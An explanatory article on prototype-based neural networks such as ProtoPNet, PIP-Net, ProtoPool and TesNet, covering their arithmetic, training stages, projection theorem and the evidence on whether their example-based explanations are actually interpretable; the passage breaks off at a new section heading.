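# Prototype and case-based neural networks and the evidence on their interpretability

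## Classifying by comparison with examples

Prototype networks are neural networks that classify an input by how closely it or its parts resemble examples learned from the training data. They present those comparisons as the explanation of the result. Given a photograph of a sparrow, such a network might output a species name together with a few pairs of image fragments, such as the bird's head beside a head from a training photograph of that species. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known system of this kind, ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network"), and was presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019. ProtoPNet is a part-prototype network, meaning that it classifies an image by its similarity to prototypes that represent parts of images.

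### From pixels to a grid of vectors

A digital photograph enters the network as three colour values for each pixel. Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel would be nearly useless, because a bird that shifts slightly on its branch changes nearly every value. The network therefore converts the image into features first. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) describes deep learning as learning a hierarchy of feature extractors from data. Each layer works on the output of the layer before, so simple patterns such as edges can combine into textures, shapes and parts of objects. The part of the network that does this conversion is called the backbone. Chen and colleagues took their backbones from image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then trained them further.

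For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, ProtoPNet's backbone outputs a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector, here a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. The grid preserves the layout of the picture, so the top left cell corresponds to the top left of the photograph, and the 49 cells divide the image into squares 32 pixels wide. (The correspondence is loose. Each layer mixes in information from neighbouring positions, so a cell's vector also depends on pixels outside its own square.)

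The vector at one cell is a latent patch, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. "Latent" means internal to the network, and none of the numbers comes with a label such as "striped crown". Two latent patches are close if their numbers are nearly the same. Closeness is usually measured by squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Training adjusts the backbone so that these distances help tell classes apart, but it does not guarantee that they match how similar the patches look to a person.

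A prototype is a stored vector of the same length as each latent patch's vector. ProtoPNet compares each prototype with all 49 latent patches of a new image and keeps the score of the best match. It then classifies the image using a weighted sum of these scores.

### Learned prototypes and stored cases

A stored case is an unaltered record of one particular item, whereas a prototype starts as a set of adjustable numbers. Training moves the prototype around the latent space to wherever it best helps classification. If no training image has a patch there, the prototype cannot be shown as a picture. ProtoPNet deals with this through projection, a training step that replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of the same class. With ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, the finished network refers to at most 2,000 fragments of real photographs, selected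 by optimisation.

Psychologists had argued over a similar distinction long before. In the 1960s Michael Posner and Steven Keele proposed that people form an impression of a category's central tendency, a prototype, and judge new items against it. Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, used the word for the clearest cases of a category, such as a robin rather than a penguin for birds, and warned that speaking of a single prototype is mostly "a convenient grammatical fiction". Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, defended the rival exemplar theory, in which people judge a new item only by comparing it with individual items they remember. The evidence for a category is the new item's summed similarity to the category's remembered members, divided by its summed similarity to all remembered items. People may use both prototypes and exemplars. Bowman, Iwashita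 and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, scanned participants while they learned two species of cartoon animal and found neural correlates of both kinds of representation during learning, but only of prototypes in the final test. In computer science the same intuition produced case-based reasoning, which Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, define as solving a new problem by remembering a similar one and reusing what was learned from it. Their example is a physician who is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier because a new patient has similar symptoms.

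In part-prototype networks, the training that pulls a prototype towards a cluster of patches resembles prototype theory, and projection onto a real fragment resembles exemplar theory. Chen and colleagues describe their network's process as case-based reasoning. For Aamodt and Plaza, though, a typical case carries rich, structured information, which a feature vector with a class attached does not, and a typical case-based system can adapt an old solution to new circumstances. The proviso about hair colour matters more than whether the label fits. A match supports a diagnosis only if the two cases are alike in the relevant respects, and a similarity score is a single number that does not show which respects were alike.

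### Interpretable by design

Most methods for explaining neural networks are post-hoc, meaning that they compute an explanation afterwards for a model that wasn't designed to explain itself. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels that appear to have mattered most to an output. A model is interpretable by design if its own computation serves as the explanation. Chen and colleagues place ProtoPNet in this group because the comparisons it displays are ones it used to classify the image.

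Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and co-author of ProtoPNet, makes the general case for such models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, an essay published in final form in 2019, Rudin (2018) opposes using black boxes for decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis. She uses the term for models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend or are kept secret for commercial reasons.

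The argument starts from faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the output. If a separate explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and the original would be unnecessary. Any explanation worth having alongside a black box must therefore differ from it in some cases. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has reason to distrust the explanation in all of them.

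A model that reproduces another model's outputs may still compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Saliency maps have a different flaw, which is that they show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network did with them. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a picture of a dog.

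Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires a black box, the belief that leads people to accept these defects. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results, based on the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy falls within a small margin of the best. Finite data often leave this set large and varied, in which case it probably contains at least one model simple enough to understand. Where such a model exists, using a black box sacrifices understanding for no real gain in accuracy. Rudin therefore suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

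The point about faithfulness is nearly a matter of logic. Some approximations may still be useful, but whoever offers one should show where it errs. The Rashomon argument is weaker because it gives a reason to expect that accurate, interpretable models exist but doesn't show that one exists for a given problem or that anyone can find it. Rudin also concedes that building them can take much more computation and expert time. The best evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and arrests. For images, Rudin points to prototype networks themselves, which at the time were nearly as accurate as the networks they were derived from.

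This argument leaves a gap, because a person can follow a list of three rules from start to finish but can follow ProtoPNet only from the similarity scores onwards. The weighted sum of the scores is simple arithmetic, but the scores themselves come from a backbone with millions of parameters, which is a black box in Rudin's own sense. Users also see pictures that stand for the vectors rather than the vectors themselves, and a picture can misrepresent the comparison just as a post-hoc explanation can misrepresent a model.

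Later work has blurred the boundary further. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), a paper on a model for gastrointestinal images, describes recent methods that extract prototypes from trained networks without retraining the backbone. One decomposes an existing classification layer into part-prototypes and keeps the original accuracy. Whether the resulting model is "interpretable by design" depends on whether the extracted prototypes determine its decisions or only describe them.

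### Four claims in one sentence

"This looks like that" sounds like a single statement about an image. It contains at least four, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. The prototypes determine the decision. If so, removing a prototype should change the class scores by the amount that its similarity and weight imply.
2. The highlighted region is what the network used. Altering pixels inside the region should then change the similarity score, and altering pixels elsewhere should barely affect it.
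3. The match looks like a match to a person. People who see the two fragments without the score should find them alike, and alike in the respect that mattered to the network.
4. Seeing the match helps the person judge the decision. People with the explanation should be better at telling correct outputs from mistakes than people who see the output alone.

Whether the prototypes determine the decision depends largely on the architecture. In ProtoPNet they do so almost by design, because the final sum has no other inputs. The accuracy of the highlighting depends on how the software turns a coarse grid of scores into a coloured region on a photograph, and one can check it by changing the image and running the network again. Inspecting the network cannot settle the two claims about people, which require human judgments. The second also requires controlled experiments in which participants assess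 decisions.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A network may base its decision entirely on its prototypes while the display highlights the wrong part of the bird. Two fragments may look alike to a person because both show a wing, although the backbone matched them on the green foliage behind it. *This looks like what?*, a survey of part-prototype models by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), reproduces a case from dermatology in which PIP-Net, a later network of this type, learned a prototype for coloured patches that appear only in photographs of benign skin lesions. The patches are a confound, because they occur with the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. The explanation is accurate, since the patches do look alike and the network did use them, and it can show a dermatologist that the model is unsafe because it relies on a bad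 reason. In other cases, a persuasive pair of pictures makes a wrong answer more believable. An explanation that is accurate or looks right is therefore not necessarily useful.

### Birds, cars and the size of the field

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of photographs. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) contains about 12,000 pictures of 200 bird species and is the standard test for these models. Stanford Cars contains about 16,000 pictures of 196 kinds of car. Both test fine-grained classification, in which the classes share an overall form and differ in details. A clay-coloured sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow, for example, have the same parts in the same places. Explanations by parts suit this task, since a birdwatcher would also point to the head or the wing bars. CUB also includes the positions of body parts in each photograph, so researchers can check whether a prototype keeps landing on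 the same part. Chen and colleagues trained with only the species labels, not these positions, but they did crop each bird picture to a box around the bird. Cropping removes much of the background and leaves the model fewer confounds to learn, so results on cropped and uncropped pictures are not directly comparable.

Images of birds and cars are also an easy test, because the object is usually large and in plain view, and little detail is lost when the software shrinks the picture to 224 pixels a side. Elhadri and colleagues point out that medical images are far larger, with millions of pixels in a mammogram and billions in a scanned tissue slide.

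The same survey started with 1,395 papers from 2019 to 2025 that cite ProtoPNet and kept the 53 that were on part-prototype models and appeared in 17 leading conferences and journals. Of these, 42 concern images, four concern sequences and two concern text, with one each on graphs, sound, video, vision-language models and multimodal data. The count covers the core of the subject but leaves out much related work, including workshop papers and anything that does not cite ProtoPNet.

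The number of papers in this selection rose until 2023, then fell in both 2024 and 2025. Part of the drop may be an artefact, since four of the five surveys in the collection date from 2023 and the database contains errors about where papers appeared. Elhadri and colleagues also suggest that hard open problems and the lack of a clear direction have slowed the field, and they find that part-prototype models are not yet a competitive alternative to post-hoc methods. Of the 53 papers, 45 present methods and only three analyse existing ones, so most of the published evidence that these networks are interpretable comes from researchers proposing new ones.

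## How ProtoPNet predicts and how it is trained

Chen and colleagues illustrate ProtoPNet's arithmetic with a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, which the backbone converts into a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches. The backbone adds two small layers to those of a standard image classifier, and these transform each cell's vector independently of its neighbours. The last layer also squeezes every number in a latent patch into the range from 0 to 1. The remaining calculations are long but simple enough to check with a calculator.

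### From distances to a species name

ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² between every latent patch and every prototype. With 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes (ten for each of 200 species), that makes 98,000 distances for one photograph. The network converts each of them into a similarity score:

$$\text{similarity} = \log\left(\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when a patch exactly matches a prototype. An exact match scores log(1/ε), or about 9.2 if ε is 0.0001. The score falls towards zero as the distance grows.

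Chen and colleagues print the scores from two worked examples, the sparrow and a red-bellied woodpecker. Solving the formula for d² gives the distances behind them (ignoring ε, which barely matters here):

| Part of the photograph | Species of the prototype | Similarity score | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker's head | Red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 | 0.0015 |
| Woodpecker's wing | Red-bellied woodpecker | 4.392 | 0.013 |
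| Sparrow's head | Clay-coloured sparrow | 3.954 | 0.02 |
| Best match for a Brewer's sparrow head | Brewer's sparrow | 1.447 | 0.31 |

The formula magnifies differences between close matches. Halving the squared distance from 0.02 to 0.01 adds about 0.7 to the score, while halving it from 20 to 10 adds less than 0.05. If a latent patch has 128 numbers, they typically differ from the prototype's by 0.0125 at a squared distance of 0.02 and by about 0.05 at a squared distance of 0.31. Both differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the closer match scores nearly three times as high.

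For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. This makes the position of a part irrelevant, which helps because birds perch anywhere in the frame. It also throws information away. Two visible wing bars score no higher than one, and a head prototype that best matches a tail counts as much as one that matches a head. Several prototypes can also match the same cell. Elhadri and colleagues list the inability to count parts, or to represent how parts relate to one another, among the limits of part-prototype networks in general. (The full grid of 49 scores is the activation map, from which the software draws the highlighted region on the photograph.)

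The 2,000 remaining scores then go to the final layer, which has one weight for each pair of prototype and species, or 400,000 in all. To score a species, the network multiplies each prototype's similarity score by its weight for that species and adds up the results. Later designs changed how the similarity scores are computed more than how they are used. *Beyond L2* (2026), a paper on explanations for several such networks, describes the same linear final step regardless of how a network computes its scores.

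In the woodpecker example, ProtoPNet multiplies the head's similarity of 6.499 by a weight of 1.180, which adds 7.669 points to the red-bellied woodpecker's score. The wing contributes 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950, and a further match contributes 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310. These three matches add up to 16.929, but the species scores 32.736 in total, so almost half of its score comes from matches that the illustration omits. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a similar species, scores 16.886, and its best match contributes only 2.565.

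Finally, the softmax function turns the species scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the 200 probabilities add up to 1. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The clay-coloured sparrow scores 27.895 and the cardinal 5.662, which gives odds of more than four billion to one in favour of the sparrow. Single ProtoPNets misidentify roughly one cropped bird in five, so these odds don't show how reliable the prediction is.

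### Training the backbone and the prototypes together

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages: gradient descent on the backbone and prototypes, projection of the prototypes, and refitting of the last layer. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's parameters to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. In the first stage, it is meant to produce a latent space in which the patches that identify a species lie close to that species' prototypes.

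The loss has three terms. Cross-entropy penalises the network for giving the correct species a low probability. The cluster cost pulls images towards prototypes of their own species:

$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in \mathrm{patches}(f(x_i))} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

Here n is the number of training images, xᵢ is one image and yᵢ its species, f is the backbone, and P with the subscript yᵢ is the set of prototypes that belong to that species. For each image, the formula takes the squared distance of the closest pair of a latent patch and a prototype of the right species, then averages over the images. The separation cost does the opposite for prototypes of the wrong species:

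$$\mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in \mathrm{patches}(f(x_i))} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

The minus sign makes the loss fall as the nearest prototype from another class moves away. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues gave the cluster cost a coefficient of 1 and the separation cost 0.1 for images of this size.

Without the cluster cost, a prototype could help classification while lying far from any real patch, and projection would then move it a long way. The separation cost adds a penalty for prototypes of generic parts, such as an eye that looks the same in fifty species. The cluster cost is weaker than its name suggests, because it requires only that each image have one patch near one of its species' ten prototypes. A prototype that is never the nearest is unaffected by this cost, and only the cross-entropy term draws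 it towards the data.

Chen and colleagues hold the final layer fixed during this stage. The weight between a prototype and its own species is 1, and its weight for any other species is −0.5. If the weights could change from the start, the network could use a prototype assigned to sparrows as evidence for gulls, and the assignment would mean little. They justify the negative weights by saying that a patch too close to another species' prototype then lowers the probability of the correct species.

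Softmax would have the same effect even without negative weights. If S is a species' summed similarity to its own ten prototypes and T is the sum over all 2,000, the species' score is S − 0.5(T − S), which equals 1.5S − 0.5T. Since 0.5T is the same for every species, it cancels in the softmax. Weights of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for the others therefore produce the same probabilities as weights of 1.5 and 0.

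CUB has only about 30 training images per species, so Chen and colleagues added rotated, skewed and mirrored copies until each species had about 1,200. In the version of the network they describe in full, they first froze the pretrained layers and trained only the two extra layers and the prototypes for five passes through the data. They then trained everything together for five more passes, with a learning rate thirty times lower for the pretrained layers. This presumably protects the pretrained features while the prototypes are still far from useful positions.

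Several of these choices had little justification at first. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer asked why Chen and colleagues had chosen this distance and ten prototypes per class, remarking that people probably look at fewer than ten regions. Later work suggests that the distance mattered. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues describe these networks as hard to train because they are highly sensitive to their settings. The sensitivity fell sharply when they replaced ProtoPNet's distance with a measure of the angle between vectors. Elhadri and colleagues report that different training runs also find different prototypes, so two networks with the same design and data can give different explanations for the same bird.

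The loss terms are also defined for photographs of a single species. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) adapts them to images with several labels by averaging each term over the image's labels.

### Projection onto real patches

The second stage moves each prototype to the nearest real latent patch of its own species:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

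Z_j is the set of all latent patches from training images of the prototype's species. Without the restriction to one species, the nearest patch might come from another species, and a clay-coloured sparrow prototype would then be illustrated with a picture of a Brewer's sparrow.

Projection also lets ProtoPNet show its prototypes without a decoder. An earlier network by Li and colleagues used a trained decoder to turn its prototypes into pictures, but the decoder failed to produce realistic ones from natural photographs.

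Projection has to be a separate step because gradient descent changes prototypes continuously, while the real patches form a discrete set. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019), which adapts the method to classes arranged in a tree, explains that its training alternates between the two steps because it could not use gradient descent while forcing every prototype to equal a real patch at all times. Chen and colleagues show that the computation needed to search every patch of every training image grows at the same rate as that of an ordinary network layer.

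The backbone has to stay frozen after the last projection. Altering it would change the latent patches of each prototype's source photograph, and the stored prototype would no longer equal any of them.

Two prototypes can also be projected onto the same patch. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two of the prototypes most similar to a common tern are identical, each with a weight of 1.323, so they count as one prototype with a weight of 2.646. This doesn't harm the prediction, but the 2,000 prototypes may represent fewer than 2,000 distinct patches.

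### The projection theorem

Moving 2,000 prototypes at once could ruin the classifier. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it leaves a prediction unchanged. Let m′ be the number of prototypes per class and δ a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far the prototypes may move. The correct class's score can then fall by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

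and the score of any other class can rise by at most the same amount. If the top class leads the runner-up by at least 2Δmax, projection cannot change the prediction.

The required lead is large. For any δ between 0 and 1, (1+δ)(2−δ) lies between 2 and 2.25. With ten prototypes per class, Δmax is therefore at least 6.9, and the lead must be at least about 13.9, which corresponds to softmax odds of about a million to one. For a δ of 0.5, the lead must be 16.2.

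The woodpecker's score is 15.85 higher than the red-cockaded woodpecker's, which is enough for the theorem to apply at some values of δ but not at others. This comparison is rough because the printed scores come from after the last layer was refitted. In the common tern example, the evidence for a black tern is almost as strong, so the theorem does not guarantee that the prediction will stay the same. Yet a small shift in the prototypes is most likely to change the prediction when species are easily confused.

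The theorem also rests on these assumptions:

- Before projection, the network classifies the image correctly.
- For every prototype, the image's nearest latent patch remains the same one after projection.
- Every prototype of the correct class has a patch of the image within a squared distance of 1−δ, and projection moves the prototype by at most √(1+δ)−1 times its distance from that patch.
- Prototypes of the other classes obey a similar limit on movement, with a small correction for ε.
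- All classes have the same number of prototypes, with weights of 1 to their own class and 0 to the others.

The actual weights at this point are 1 and −0.5, but the assumed weights give the same class ranking, as the softmax calculation showed. The negative weights only increase the differences between class scores by half, so the required lead becomes 20.8.

The limits on distance and movement are harder to meet. Each of the correct class's ten prototypes must have a reasonably close patch in the image, so an image of a bird facing away from the camera could fail because of a single prototype for its face. The image's closest patch must also be at least 2.4 times as far from the prototype's old position as the prototype moves, because √(1+δ)−1 is always below 0.42. The photograph that supplies the new patch fails this condition whenever the prototype moves, because its closest patch is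 the prototype's new position and the two distances are therefore equal. Excluding that photograph is harmless, since projection can only raise its similarity to the prototype, but it illustrates how the theorem tends to leave out the closest matches.

The bound is looser than it needs to be. As δ approaches zero, the distance the prototypes may move also approaches zero, yet the formula still allows each class score to change by 6.9. A similarity score falls only if the distance grows. Under the assumptions, the squared distance for a correct-class prototype grows by a factor of at most 1+δ, so its similarity score can fall by at most log(1+δ). With δ at 0.1, this and similar reasoning for the other classes reduce the required lead from 14.7 to about 2. This requires that no prototype move by more than about 5% of its distance from the image's nearest patch.

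The theorem supports the general idea that small prototype movements do little damage, and the cluster cost helps keep movements small. But the theorem doesn't establish that they are small in a given network. Anyone who trains one can measure the effect of projection by classifying the same images before and after it and counting the predictions that change.

### Refitting the last layer

With the backbone and prototypes frozen, Chen and colleagues adjust the 400,000 weights of the final layer. They minimise

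$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CrsEnt}_i + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j:\,p_j \notin P_k} \lvert w^{(k,j)} \rvert$$

where CrsEnt is the cross-entropy for one image, K is the number of classes and w is the weight between prototype j and class k. The penalty adds up the absolute sizes of all weights between prototypes and foreign classes, which number 398,000 for the birds. A penalty of this form, known as an L1 penalty, tends to push weights to zero rather than merely shrink them. The problem is convex, so it has no poor local solutions in which the optimisation could get stuck.

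The stated purpose of pushing the weights on other species' prototypes toward zero is to avoid explanations of the form "this bird is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a gull". With the initial weights, each species' score is reduced by the image's similarity to the 1,990 prototypes of other species, which are too many for anyone to read through. When those weights are near zero, the score depends mainly on the species' own ten prototypes.

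For the initial weights, though, this gain is only presentational. Adding 0.5 to every weight turns 1 and −0.5 into 1.5 and 0 without changing any probability, so the refit can remove the original negative weights without losing accuracy. More importantly, it gives each prototype its own weight, such as 1.180 for the woodpecker's head, and compensates for any damage from projection. Chen and colleagues report that the refit improves accuracy further.

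The penalty discourages negative weights but does not forbid them. Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's final weights as constrained to be positive, which is more than this objective guarantees. A foreign weight, positive or negative, stays nonzero if it reduces the classification error by more than it increases the penalty. Small foreign weights can also add up. If 1,990 foreign prototypes had an average similarity of 1 and a weight of 0.001 each, they would contribute about 2 points, nearly as much as the best red-cockaded match in the woodpecker example.

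### Pruning background prototypes

Some prototypes represent background scenery. Chen and colleagues show a case where the green background behind a downy woodpecker lies close to prototypes of green background from images of a bay-breasted warbler and a ruby-throated hummingbird. They point out that the background carries some information, since foliage suggests a woodland bird rather than a seabird, but that it can also cause errors because many species live in the woods.

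An automatic procedure can remove prototypes that show background by checking the training patches closest to each prototype. If those patches come from a mixture of species, the prototype usually shows background. *ProtoMIL* (2021), which adapts ProtoPNet to microscope slides, finds the k training patches nearest to each prototype and removes the prototype if fewer than r of them come from its class. The later layers then need refitting to compensate for the removed prototypes.

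This rule tests whether a prototype is specific to a class, not whether it shows a bird. It can delete good prototypes, because related species often share a wing pattern or a bill. *ProtoPShare* (2020) reports that around 30% of the prototypes removed by ProtoPNet's pruning represented significant parts rather than background.

Pruning can also make the opposite error, which is more worrying, and keep a prototype it should remove. It removes prototypes for background that is useless for classification, but a confound is correlated with the label by definition, so the image patches nearest to its prototype will mostly come from one class and the rule will keep it. If every training photograph of an albatross showed open sea, a prototype for the sea could easily survive pruning, as could one for the coloured patches that appear only beside benign skin lesions.

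### What the finished network guarantees

Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, so anyone can see how many points each prototype contributed. Projection ensures that every prototype is the latent patch of a real photograph of the right species, but not that the patch shows a meaningful part.

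Even the readable part is long, so an explanation normally shows only a few of the highest matches, and these may not settle the result. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* with an invented classifier for two species of penguin. Its five prototypes include an emperor penguin's beak, an emperor's yellow neck patch and a royal penguin's beak. In one image, the royal beak has the highest similarity, 8, and the royal penguin wins by 115 points to 47. In another, the royal beak is again the best match with a score of 8, but the emperor's beak and neck patch score 6 and 7 instead of 1 and 3, and the emperor penguin wins by 137 to 115. A display that shows only the best match would give the same explanation for both predictions.

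Soria and colleagues then asked how many of the highest similarity scores a person would need to know before the remaining ones could not change the prediction. For a ProtoPNet trained on CUB, the average was 239, with 217 for correct predictions and 352 for mistakes. The number was about 25 for Stanford Cars, and of the seven datasets, only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, required fewer than ten.

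These figures describe a worst case. The calculation allows the unseen scores to take any values between zero and the lowest displayed score, including combinations that no photograph would produce. A reader who knows the typical scores could therefore be fairly confident of the decision after seeing many fewer matches. But the usual display of up to ten matches is not enough to prove the decision, and the complete sum that would prove it is too long for most people to use.

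The backbone determines everything that comes before the sum, and it is trained with cross-entropy, the cluster cost and the separation cost. These all depend on species labels and distances in the latent space, and none of them measures whether the photographs look alike. Gradient descent could therefore place a striped head close to a striped wing if that helped to separate two species.

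## Sharing, pruning and arranging prototypes

ProtoPNet has 2,000 bird prototypes because it assigns ten to every species, whether or not the species has ten distinctive parts. Species cannot share prototypes, so two sparrow species with the same eye need two eye prototypes, and the total grows with the number of species. The separation cost then pushes those two prototypes apart in the latent space, although a person would call them the same. Elhadri and colleagues say that a small set is easier to read but a larger one lets the network learn more meaningful prototypes, and that nobody yet knows how to find the best number.

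### Merging prototypes that respond alike

*ProtoPShare* starts from a fully trained ProtoPNet and merges its prototypes step by step. Because the separation cost has pushed similar prototypes apart, distance in the latent space is a poor guide to which ones belong together. The method instead compares how two prototypes respond to the training images:

$$s(p, \tilde p) = \frac{1}{\sum_{x} \big(g(x, p) - g(x, \tilde p)\big)^2}$$

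Here g(x, p) is the highest similarity score between prototype p and any latent patch of image x. Two prototypes that score alike on every image get a high value, even if they are far apart in latent space. Each step merges roughly 5 to 15% of the prototypes. Merging a pair removes one prototype, assigns the other to the removed prototype's species, and adds the removed prototype's weights to those of the one that remains. A short refit of the last layer follows. In one case, eighteen prototypes from seventeen species were merged into one that represents a belly brighter than the wings.

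With ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer backbone, merging reduced the 2,000 bird prototypes to 400 and gave an accuracy of 74.7%. A ProtoPNet trained with 400 prototypes from the start reached 72.6%, so it helps to learn many prototypes and merge them later. Even merging random pairs worked surprisingly well until about half the prototypes had been merged away, which suggests that many were redundant.

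The comparison uses only the highest score in each image and does not account for where that score occurs. If the same birds have red heads and red tails, a head prototype and a tail prototype could get similar scores and be merged.

### Drawing on a common pool

*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, a model that learns during training which prototypes to share between classes. It has a single pool of 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species. Each species has ten slots, and each slot holds a probability for every prototype in the pool. These probabilities all start at about 0.005, and by the end of training one in each slot is close to 1.

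Choosing one prototype is an all-or-nothing step, which gradient descent cannot adjust directly. ProtoPool therefore uses a smooth substitute, the Gumbel-Softmax:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((q_i + \eta_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{m} \exp\big((q_m + \eta_m)/\tau\big)}$$

The slot's learned value for prototype i is qᵢ, and ηᵢ is random noise that gives other prototypes a chance of being selected early on. A lower temperature τ concentrates the probability on one prototype. For values of 2, 1 and 0 without noise, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first prototype a probability above 0.9999. An extra loss term discourages a species from filling several slots with the same prototype. Projection then uses the nearest patch from any of the species that share the prototype.

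ProtoPool also changes the score to focal similarity, which is a prototype's highest similarity in the image minus its average over all cells. A foliage prototype that has a similarity of 4 everywhere gets 0, while a striped-wing prototype with a peak of 6.10 and an average of 0.52 gets 5.58. This discourages prototypes for background that fills the image. It would do little against a small confound, such as a coloured patch in one corner, because that also produces a narrow peak.

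With ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% on CUB with 202 prototypes, slightly more than ProtoPNet's 79.5% with 1,655. But each ProtoPool prototype serves about ten species on average, because the species have up to 2,000 slots in total. A match with yellow feathers therefore supports many species at once, and only the combination of matches separates them.

Other researchers have struggled to train ProtoPool. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, reached only 49.5% on Stanford Cars with a smaller backbone, while Rymarczyk and colleagues reported 89.3%. *Beyond L2* reports failed attempts to train ProtoPool on photographs of flowers and pets.

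### A sparse scoring sheet

A short list of prototypes can also be hard to interpret. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with clip-art pictures, where those in one class contain a sun or a dog and those in the other contain neither. A network that expects all images of a class to share prototypes could use a single prototype for both the sun and the dog. The list would be shorter, but that prototype wouldn't correspond to anything a person would see as one thing.

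PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it uses any class labels. Its backbone outputs one number per prototype at each cell of the grid, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that the patch belongs to each prototype. Contrastive pretraining uses two versions of every image, altered in ways a person would consider unimportant, and encourages the backbone to assign a patch to the same prototype in both. The loss for one cell is −log(z′·z″), where z′ and z″ are the two lists of probabilities. If both lists give all their probability to the same prototype, the loss is 0. If both split it evenly between the same two prototypes, the loss is 0.69, so the loss also favours definite assignments. A second loss term penalises prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch of images, because otherwise the network could assign every patch to the same prototype.

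Nauta and colleagues then train the whole network to classify, forbidding negative weights in the last layer and pushing over 99% of its weights to zero. The PIP-Nets in *Beyond L2* had about 770 possible prototypes, so at that level of sparsity each bird species would have fewer than eight nonzero weights on average. Because no weight is negative, finding a part in an image can only add to a class's score. An image without familiar parts scores close to zero for every class, so PIP-Net can leave it unclassified. ProtoPNet's softmax, by contrast, always divides 100% among the known species.

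In PIP-Net, a prototype is one position in the backbone's output. The network stores no separate vector for it and has no projection step. The software illustrates each prototype with training patches that score highly at that position. These patches are examples of what activates the prototype, whereas ProtoPNet's picture shows the source of the vector that the network compares with the image. How good PIP-Net's illustration is depends on how well the examples agree, which researchers can check with a purity metric, the share of a prototype's patches that show the same body part. One PIP-Net in *Beyond L2* reached 82.7% on CUB.

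### Prototypes at right angles

TesNet keeps ten prototypes per species but tries to make each of them contribute something different. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, treat prototypes as directions and measure similarity by the dot product. For vectors of length 1, this is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). Their loss includes the term

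$$L_{\mathrm{orth}} = \sum_{c} \lVert B_c B_c^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2$$

The rows of B_c are the prototypes of class c, so the product contains the dot product of every pair. The norm adds up the squared differences between this product and the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term is therefore zero only if every prototype has length 1 and is orthogonal to the others in its class. Another term pushes classes apart by comparing the subspaces their prototypes span. In a supplement, Wang and colleagues show that ProtoPNet's prototypes correlate with one another, while TesNet's are nearly orthogonal.

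This improves accuracy to 82.7% on CUB with ResNet-34, but the model still has 2,000 prototypes. Orthogonal prototypes can also match the same part of a bird. A latent patch halfway between two of them has a dot product of 0.71 with each and may be the best match for both.

### Arranging prototypes in a tree

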